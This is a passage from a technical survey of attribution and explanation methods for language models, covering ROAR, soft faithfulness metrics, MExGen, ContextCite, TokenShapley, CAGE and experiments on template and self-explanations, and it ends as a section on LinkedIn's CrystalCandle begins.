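Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that deletion often leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may fall for that reason alone. This problem especially affects sufficiency, since a few words kept from a long review rarely make a sentence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious this can be for images. Their classifier identified 76.68% of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

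They therefore proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring share and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the network's accuracy falls further than after replacing random pixels, the attribution method has probably found informative pixels. In these experiments, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores.

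Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

ROAR takes too much computation for large models. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, a total of 450 networks for each of three image collections. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which needed 120 trainings for eight methods, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) both limited ROAR to small images because of the computation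 required. With a large language model, an evaluator would have to compute scores for the training text and then repeat the whole training for every method and level of removal.

Retraining also produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a model uses an applicant's city and ignores the postcode. If the evaluator removes the city and retrains, the new model can learn to use the postcode, and its accuracy may not fall. ROAR would then give a low score to an explanation that correctly named the city. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy between features, and recommend testing several levels of removal to detect the redundancy.

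*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported another flaw in ROAR, a bias towards blurry attribution maps, which spread their scores smoothly over neighbouring pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already raised this possibility, and found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR results to the level of the leading methods.

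### Unequal numbers of words

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed a gentler alternative to deletion that needs no retraining. It randomly masks parts of each token's internal representation in proportion to the token's attribution score, whereas ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all selected words alike. Zhao and Shan adapted this approach to generative models to test ReAGent.

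In the version that Huang and Chan describe, every token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, the program keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps each embedding with probability $1 - s_i$. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

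Soft-NS stands for normalised soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalised soft comprehensiveness. $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the movement when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is the movement when they are more likely to be removed, and $\Delta_0$ is the movement when every embedding is zero. Higher values are better on both tests.

Huang and Chan noticed that these tests favor methods with high average scores. Such methods keep more words in the sufficiency test and remove more in the comprehensiveness test, whether or not they identify the right ones. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while six established methods got between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM did better, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words. ReAGent won 17 of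 18 comparisons on tests that didn't correct for this, so high average scores may explain part of its lead.

Their remedy is to fix the expected share of words, $\pi$, for every method. The program raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, which it chooses so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 have an average of 0.28. With $\alpha = ½$ they become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average rises to 0.47. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

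This makes the comparison fairer but alters the scores, so the test measures only how well the adjusted scores do, not whether their original sizes were right. Unfamiliar inputs also remain a problem, because the program still sets embeddings to zero.

Grad-ELLM led on Soft-NC in the corrected tests, as described earlier, but no method dominated on Soft-NS. Excluding ReAGent and random scores, the Soft-NS averages ranged from 0.487 to 0.505 for one model and from 0.454 to 0.467 for the other. Only gradient times input ranked in the top three for both models. In another test, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, raw attention weights ranked first on Soft-NS and Grad-ELLM ranked fifth of eight.

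The ranking of methods also depended on whether the model recalculated its attention weights after some embeddings were zeroed, as it normally does. When Huang and Chan kept the original weights instead, Grad-ELLM dropped to seventh of nine on Soft-NC for one of the two smaller models. Keeping the weights tests what each token supplied through the original attention pattern, whereas recalculating them tests how the model would respond to the altered input.

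The corrected tests also provide little support for short explanations. Huang and Chan found that attribution methods outperformed random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 50%. They could not tell whether the model needs many words for context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A template that names two words from a 20-word review uses only the top 10% of the ranking, where these tests showed no advantage over choosing words at random.

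## Attributing answers to long documents

People often use language models to summarise long reports or answer questions about them, but scoring every token of such a prompt is impractical. Sampled Shapley values with Captum's default of 25 orders would take 125,000 model runs for a 5,000-token report. Most of the scores would also be close to zero. If a news article mentions a motorway five times, deleting one mention hardly changes the summary, because the model can use the other four.

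The output is also harder to measure. An analyst can easily follow the probability of a one-word answer such as "hiking", but a model can word a summary in many ways, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a change. Many commercial models return text but no probabilities.

MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models) deals with both problems. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, designed it to score whole sentences first, then smaller parts of only the most important ones. It can also work from the text of the answers alone.

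### Sentences first, then words

MExGen works in four steps:

1. Split the document into sentences and score each one.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Pick the top few sentences, leaving out any below a chosen threshold.
4. Split the chosen sentences into phrases or words, keep the others whole, and score all the pieces again.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences per article for the smallest summarisation model, and the top quarter of sentences for larger models. For questions about a single paragraph, they split only the top sentence into words.

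This saves a lot of computation. For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word in turn takes 800 model runs. MExGen can delete each of the 40 sentences in turn, then each of the 20 words in the highest-scoring sentence and each of the 39 other sentences again, which takes 99 runs.

The scores can come from any perturbation method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three: leave-one-out (another name for feature ablation), C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME reduces the computation LIME needs by using about five to ten altered documents per piece of text, with at most three pieces missing from each. L-SHAP reduces the computation for Shapley values by removing a piece only in combination with its near neighbours. Hong and Roth used L-SHAP to get the scores for their templates.

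The first round can miss important sentences. For the larger models, this round used leave-one-out regardless of which method later scored the phrases. If an article states its main fact in two sentences, both may score too low for MExGen to split them into phrases, just as Dave's job and city both scored zero in the Captum example.

### Turning a text into a number

A perturbation method needs a number that goes up or down when the document changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the function that produces this number a scalarizer. When the model's probabilities are available, their scalarizer is the log-probability of the original answer given the altered document, averaged over the answer's tokens.

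When only the model's text output is available, the model generates a new answer from the altered document, and a second, smaller model measures how similar the new answer is to the original. BERTScore does this by matching the tokens of the two answers by their embeddings. Another measure is the probability that the smaller model assigns to the original answer given the new one. Nguyen pointed out that generating a new answer is a different experiment from scoring a fixed one.

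Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short text about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. The first sentence, which calls her an American singer, songwriter and actress, stays in place throughout.

| Rest of the text | Model's answer | Similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Not in the context" | 0.01 |
| "Born and raised in Houston" | "She was born and raised in Houston" | 1.0 |
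| "Born in Houston" | "She was born in Houston" | 0.4 |

Removing "and raised" lowers the similarity by 0.6, although both answers name the right city. A template that listed "raised" among the main reasons for the answer would mislead readers into thinking the word affected which city the model named, when it only affected the wording.

The choice of scalarizer affects the rankings. For one summarisation model, rankings based on text comparison correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where the model provides them. Of the alternatives, BERTScore came closest to the log-probability rankings.

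### Automated and human tests of MExGen

The automated tests removed the highest-scoring pieces until 20% of the document's tokens were gone, and measured how much the output changed along the way. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP software library, had at least as many runs as MExGen. The rows use different output measures, so only figures within a row are comparable.

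| Task | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| Longer news summaries | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
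| Questions about a paragraph | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. Leave-one-out, the simplest version, is nearly as good as the others, so most of the advantage probably comes from how MExGen divides the document. These tests resemble comprehensiveness and don't measure sufficiency.

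MExGen also did better than asking a model which parts of an article mattered most for its summary. With DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, the best version of MExGen scored 12.7 against 10.5 on one set of articles and 14.1 against 13.5 on the other. The gap was much larger for an 8-billion-parameter IBM model when MExGen could use the model's log-probabilities (19.0 against 9.5, and 17.4 against 7.1).

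The results of the human study differed from those of the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed coloured explanations of DistilBART's news summaries to 88 people at a large technology company who worked with language models. When asked which explanation better showed how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose those based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on log-probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had done about equally well in the automated tests. They did not significantly prefer C-LIME to PartitionSHAP, which had done much worse in those tests on the same model and kind of article (9.4 against 13.6). They also had no clear preference between phrases and whole sentences, choosing phrases 56% of the time and sentences 44%.

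The participants saw only the article, the summary and the colours, so their answers measure plausibility. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceptions, but also say its results align with the automated ones. This claim is hard to reconcile with the result for PartitionSHAP.

### ContextCite

In 2024, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published ContextCite, a simpler method that scores sentences and stops there. It removes each sentence of the document with a probability of one half, computes the probability $p$ of the original answer given what is left, and repeats this for $n$ random versions. It then fits a linear formula:

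$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j z_{ij}\Bigr]^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

As in LIME, $z_{ij}$ marks whether version $i$ contains sentence $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. The formula predicts the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 2 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of this answer by about seven. The last term penalises every non-zero weight, so sentences with little effect get a score of exactly zero. Because most answers depend on few sentences, the method can work with fewer runs than the document has sentences.

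*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many random versions of a text ContextCite needs. In one task, Llama 3 had to find the value for a given key in a list of about 5,000 tokens. ContextCite identified the right entry 83% of the time with 8 versions and every time with 64. On questions about Wikipedia pages, its F1 score for finding the passage with the answer rose from 0.33 with 8 versions to 0.41 with 64, and stayed at 0.41 with 256.

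ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, so it does not work with models that return only text. It also removes half of the document at a time, whereas C-LIME removes at most three pieces. ContextCite's scores therefore reflect how the model behaves on much more heavily altered documents.

### Single names and numbers

A sentence in an answer can draw on several sources. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a model recommends a drug, and a doctor may want to check its statements about migraine frequency and liver toxicity separately. Their method, TokenShapley, scores each token in the document by its contribution to one chosen token in the answer.

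TokenShapley stores a numerical representation of the words before each token in the document. To explain a date in the answer, it searches the document for the places whose preceding words are most similar to the question and the answer up to that date. In the tested version, the token at the closest place is used as the prediction. The prediction scores 1 if it matches the answer and 0 if it does not, and Shapley values divide this score among the candidate places.

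Suppose the answer contains "1969", and the document has two similar places, one followed by "1969" and the other by "1971". If the "1969" place is the closer match, it makes the prediction correct whether or not the other is present, so it scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the "1971" place is the closer match, the prediction is wrong when both are present. The "1969" place then helps only when it is added first, so it scores ½, and the "1971" place scores −½.

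Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on examples in which people had marked the passage that the key words of an answer came from. With Llama 3, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples in one collection and 82.2% of 197 in another. An earlier method, which matches the model's internal representations of tokens, found it for 83.9% and 70.8%.

TokenShapley explains the predictions of a nearest-neighbour search and never runs the language model on an altered document. The search's predictions may match the answer for reasons unrelated to how the model produced it. TokenShapley also gives positive scores only to exact matches. In one of MExGen's examples, MExGen linked "M54" in an article to "motorway" in the summary. TokenShapley could not give "M54" a positive score for "motorway".

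### A trained substitute for closed models

MExGen has to run the language model again for every document it explains, which can be expensive with a commercial model. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of this work once, in advance. They collect prompts and responses from the closed model and train a small network to give each pair a number called its energy. Real pairs should get low energy and mismatched pairs high energy. They then train a second network, the interpreter, to select prompt sentences for a given sentence $y$ of the response by minimising

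$$E(\text{selected}, y) - E(\text{rest}, y) + \lambda \times (\text{amount selected}).$$

The selection should be small, and the selected sentences should fit $y$ well while the remaining ones fit it badly. After training, the interpreter scores a new prompt without using the closed model.

When Rezaee and colleagues trained the energy network only to distinguish the closed model's responses from those of people and other models, it mostly learned style. It preferred the correct prompt sentence to another on the same topic in just 57% of 500 tests. Adding pairs with mismatched parts of prompts and responses raised that figure to 95%.

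Training used 20,000 queries to the closed model. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so their method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But the prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would need only about 15 queries per prompt, and training would save queries only after roughly 1,300 prompts.

The faithfulness test had models write biographies from lists of facts. It scored each sentence once with the model given only the selected facts and once with only the others, then subtracted the second score from the first. A higher difference means the selection is more faithful. One version of the score used a separate model to judge whether the new biography still implied the sentence, and the other used the sentence's log-probability.

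| Method | Llama 3.1: implied | Llama 3.1: log-probability | Gemma 2: implied | Gemma 2: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.147 | 0.289 | 0.014 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.130 |

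The interpreter is far better than random selection but never beats LIME. Rezaee and colleagues write that it does better than the models' own explanations on the first measure, but this is true for Llama and not for Gemma. On the second measure, looking for facts that share words with the sentence works much better than any other method. The researchers attribute this to verbatim copying, which is common when a model turns a list of facts into prose.

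### Answers that pass through written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on the document partly through that reasoning. The usual approach holds the reasoning fixed and scores only the direct effect of each prompt sentence on the answer. If the model has already copied a figure into its reasoning, deleting the original figure from the prompt may barely affect the answer, so the source of the figure gets a low score.

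*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) recovers these indirect effects with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE uses an existing method, such as deletion or Integrated Gradients, to score how much each earlier sentence influences each sentence the model writes. These scores become links in a graph. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the others so that the links into each written sentence sum to 1.

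For example, a prompt says that each of three boxes holds four pens (fact 1) and that Ana gives away two pens (fact 2). The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10, so Ana has 10 pens left." Three sentences come before the answer, and the links between them have these invented strengths:

| | From fact 1 | From fact 2 | From the reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the reasoning sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
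| To the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The direct links make fact 2 look three times as important as fact 1. Like attention rollout, CAGE multiplies the links along each path and adds up the paths. Fact 1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and fact 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so fact 1 now ranks first. For longer reasoning, let $A$ be the table of all links. One matrix calculation covers every path:

$$A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

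where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with two links, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the score. CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by 40% on average and by up to 134%. For example, the figure rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama with deletion as the base method.

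The test behind the 40% figure measures whether the scores match a person's view of which sentences the solution needs, although the abstract describes the result as a gain in faithfulness. The test also assumes that the model should use all of those sentences about equally. When Walker and Ewetz removed high-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the output's probability, CAGE gained 16% on average on the mathematics problems and 11% on two other tasks. CAGE did better in every comparison, so the improvement is consistent, though much smaller than 40%.

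Because the rescaling makes the links into every written sentence sum to 1, the scores of the prompt sentences also always sum to 1. CAGE therefore cannot show that an answer depends little on the document. If the model writes a fact that it remembers from its training, CAGE still attributes the whole fact to earlier text. However, Walker and Ewetz report that dropping the rescaling, or allowing negative links, made the results considerably worse.

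### Influence and support

A source influences an answer if changing the source would change the answer. It supports the answer if it gives a reader good reason to believe the answer. People who ask where an answer came from often want to know about both, but a source can do one without the other.

Suppose a company report contains the sentence "Sales fell 5% in 2024", and a model wrongly answers that sales rose 5%. Without that sentence, the model would not have mentioned 5%, so a deletion method gives the sentence a high score even though it contradicts the answer. Conversely, a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France fully supports the answer "Paris", but the model already learned this fact in training, so deleting the sentence changes nothing and it scores about zero.

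Instructions can influence an answer without supporting any of its claims. In an example from Rezaee and colleagues, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." The model answers with a story about a box of cookies. The instruction could well explain the choice of story, but it isn't evidence for any claim about the phrase. For one sentence of this answer, the energy-based interpreter gave the instruction a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18. When asked to score the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the instruction 0 and Gemini gave it 0.20.

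A factual sentence can also have this kind of influence. Walker and Ewetz asked a model to list three of five facts, then used CAGE to explain the second and third facts it listed. CAGE gave some of the score to the first fact listed. Walker and Ewetz think the model was keeping track of that fact to avoid repeating it. If so, the first fact affected which facts came next but did not support them.

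The methods differ in whether they measure support or influence. TokenShapley does well against human labels of where words came from, which is close to support. Xiao and colleagues measured influence on news summaries by deleting the top-scoring sentences, and there TokenShapley did less well than ContextCite with 64 random versions. Deleting TokenShapley's choices lowered the log-probability of Llama 3's summaries by 1.01, while deleting ContextCite's lowered it by 1.38. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimises this measure.

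A developer investigating a model's mistake needs to know which passages influenced the answer, while a doctor checking a recommendation needs to know which passages support it. The explanation template "This answer is based on paragraph 3" suggests both influence and support. If the system has only deletion scores, a safer wording is "Without paragraph 3, the model would probably have answered differently." To tell the doctor that paragraph 3 supports the recommendation, the system also has to compare the recommendation with the paragraph's content.

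## Template sentences tested on question-answering models

Hong and Roth used their two-round prediction test to measure how much three explanation templates improve a predictor's guesses about a model's other answers.

Researchers call this kind of test counterfactual simulation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined it for explanations that language models write themselves. In their version the predictor is a person, who can also report that the explanation isn't enough to predict the answer. A good explanation is general if it applies to inputs other than the one it was written for, and precise if the inferences people draw from it match the model's behaviour.

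### Three templates and a reworded version

Hong and Roth took their scores from MExGen. In the main experiment, each template mentioned only the highest-ranked sentence, the highest-ranked word, or both. In one example, the question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the model answered "Arthur Woolf".

- The sentence template prints "The model mainly relies on the sentence" and then quotes a full sentence from the passage, about Woolf's invention of 1804 and his patent of 1805.
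- The token template prints "The most important token for the model's prediction is" and then "Arthur".
- The hybrid template prints the whole sentence explanation and adds that the most important token within it is "Arthur".

For the reworded version, GPT-4o-mini received the question, the answer and the same selected evidence, and had to write one concise sentence without adding facts. In this example, it wrote that the model appears to rely on the information that Woolf patented his engine in 1805.

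Hong and Roth compared these with two kinds of self-explanation, the reasons a model gives in words for its own output. In one, the model answers first and then justifies the answer. In the other, it reasons step by step before answering.

### The prediction test

The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, which has no answer because the proclamation was in 2014 according to the passage. The follow-up question is what type of group the Islamic State is.

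Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered both questions. GPT-5-mini then guessed each model's answer to the follow-up, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with it. The table shows how much the explanation changed the share of guesses that exactly matched the model's answer, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
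| Sentence template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Hybrid template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Token template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Reworded version | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama, the sentence template corrected 265 guesses and spoiled 61. The token template corrected 58 and spoiled 62.

The token template can fail even when the token scores are correct, because a high-scoring token may only repeat part of an answer that the predictor has already seen. "Arthur" is half of one such answer, and in another example the template names "pseudo" for the answer "pseudo-sciences". Token scores can also miss the evidence altogether. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which a model copied its answer from the text, but none of the five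 highest-scoring tokens matched the answer. Some of the scores went to frequent words or to the wording of the question.

The reworded version reads better than the sentence template but contains less information. In the Woolf example, GPT-4o-mini left out the invention of 1804, so a predictor could not use the explanation for a follow-up question about it. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

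The hybrid template doesn't fit this account so well. It adds one word to the sentence template, yet its average gain was 8.6 points instead of 13.8. GPT-5-mini evidently made less use of the same quotation when a single word followed it. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the sentence template's average gain to 16.9 points, while naming three tokens still gained less than one point.

### Information about the passage or about the model

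A quoted sentence might help the predictor because it reveals what the model relies on, or because it contains the answer to the follow-up question. If the model usually answers correctly, a predictor that has the right answer will usually predict the model's answer too.

How much the second effect matters depends on whether the predictor could see the passage. Hong and Roth describe the predictor's input as including the passage, but the prompt in their appendix contains only the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. When asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded and given no explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890, although the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. When given the model's step-by-step reasoning, which pointed out the mismatch, GPT-5-mini correctly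 predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5-mini learned from the reasoning what the passage contained, but any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that information.

Hong and Roth tested whether quoting any sentence from the passage would work as well. For Llama, randomly picked sentences gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the sentences that MExGen ranked first. The 4.5 points can only come from information about the passage, because a random sentence contains no information about the model. Hong and Roth attribute the larger gain from top-ranked sentences to meaningful selection by the attribution method.

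The choice of sentence clearly matters, but possibly for a reason unrelated to the model. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble answerable ones by design, so two questions about a passage may often concern the same sentence. If so, a simple search for the sentence containing the first answer might have worked as well as MExGen. Two further controls would help separate these explanations: showing the predictor the full passage in both rounds, and quoting the sentence that mattered most to a different model.

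Hong and Roth ran the second kind of control only for step-by-step reasoning. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers.

| Source of the reasoning | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning works best for predicting that model, but only by a small margin. The average gain is 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 points, about nine-tenths as much, with another model's. Hong and Roth agree that most of the gain comes from information about the task.

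Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made a similar swap in a setting where the predictor had no missing passage. Their questions were mostly short profiles, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the follow-up was a real profile that differed in at most two features. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieved:

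$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it. A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is a normalised gain of 30%. Across five families of models, self-explanations achieved 30% to 36%. Explanations by a model from another family that had given the same answer achieved 28% to 33%. The advantage of a model's own explanation was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family, which is consistent but small. Most of what helped the predictor could have come from any capable model that agreed with the answer.

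Another of Hong and Roth's experiments casts doubt on the templates. They trained a small "student" model to imitate each question-answering model, with or without the explanations as extra training material. During testing, the student saw the passage and the follow-up question but no explanation. Training on template explanations changed its exact-match score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This would make sense if the quoted sentences mainly supplied passage text, which the student already had. But learning from many explanations in training is also harder than using one in a prompt, so the result isn't conclusive.

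### Dependence on the predictor

The size of the gains also depends on which model does the predicting. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from the sentence template fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, the same as for the hybrid template. Step-by-step reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points. With the sentence template, the two predictors made the same guess in only 29% of cases. They did not report a random-sentence baseline for DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear how much of the 3.9-point gain a randomly chosen sentence would also have produced.

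Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models may hardly need explanations to predict a text classifier's output. They used test sets in which the classifier was right half the time, so a model that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the label names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations, including word attributions, added little.

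Replacing the labels with names such as "Class_1" caused a different problem, because the best-scoring explanation then merely revealed which real label the code name stood for. Poché and colleagues tested predictors with up to 15 billion parameters, and stronger ones might make better use of explanations. They recommend including more cases in which the explained model is wrong. Such cases would be especially informative for the templates, because a predictor that used the quoted sentence only to find the correct answer would mispredict the model's answer.

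### How people read highlights and templates

Before they tried explaining attribution scores in sentences, researchers mostly showed them by colouring the words of a text, in a display called a saliency map. An experiment by Schuff and colleagues showed that people misread these maps. One participant was unsure why a full stop would matter and rated it 3 out of 7, although it was coloured red. Ratings also rose during the session, and readers judged a word's colour relative to the other colours in the sentence. In a second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, word length and sentence length again distorted the ratings. Word length also affected ratings in a third study, which used Integrated Gradients scores instead of random ones.

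*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the colour of one word, such as "New", changes how important its neighbour, such as "York", seems to readers. In the study, 100 people rated the importance of words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. When the colours came from random scores, a strongly coloured word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a phrase. Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase made it seem less important. With Shapley-based scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but in a different pattern. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should use single words. A token template removes the coloured neighbours, but it can name "York" without "New".

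Readers may want more than highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, most participants judged word highlighting negatively. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

Turning a saliency map into sentences is called saliency map verbalisation. In 2018, Forrest and colleagues filled templates with LIME scores for a credit dataset. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) formalised the task. To measure how much a sentence leaves out, it proposed coverage, which is the share of the total attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs, that belongs to the words the sentence mentions. With the invented scores for the Krusty Krab question, a template that names "Krusty" and the question mark covers 1.65 of 2.77, or 60%. If the template leaves out punctuation and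 names "this" instead, coverage falls to 54%.

In their own templates, they joined neighbouring words into phrases, which they considered easier to interpret than single tokens, although this reduced coverage somewhat. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read film reviews and news articles with different explanations and guessed which label a BERT classifier had chosen. The attribution scores came from Integrated Gradients.

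| | Coloured text | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews that BERT got wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| News: correct guesses | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News that BERT got wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: ease of understanding (1–7) | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

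Feldhus and colleagues conclude that templates are generally easier to understand than coloured text, but their ratings support this only for film reviews. The templates also never led to more correct guesses than the colours. GPT-3.5's sentences were the easiest to understand, though it once changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Since participants could read the whole text, they could often guess the label without any explanation, and the study had no comparison group that saw no explanations. Participants guessed less accurately where BERT was wrong, which suggests that they relied partly on their own reading.

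Hong and Roth's template experiment had no human participants, but they had run a similar test with 28 volunteers a few months earlier. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, with and without its self-explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models on the same kind of task gained about 15 to 31 percentage points in accuracy on average. The model predictor agreed with the volunteers on about 60% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

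The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

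## LinkedIn's template system for sales staff

The best-documented explanation templates in commercial use come from LinkedIn, which shows them next to predictions about its business clients. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes the system that produces them. The system explains models of tabular data, in which each client is a row of numbers, rather than language models, so the scores are for features such as last month's page views instead of tokens.

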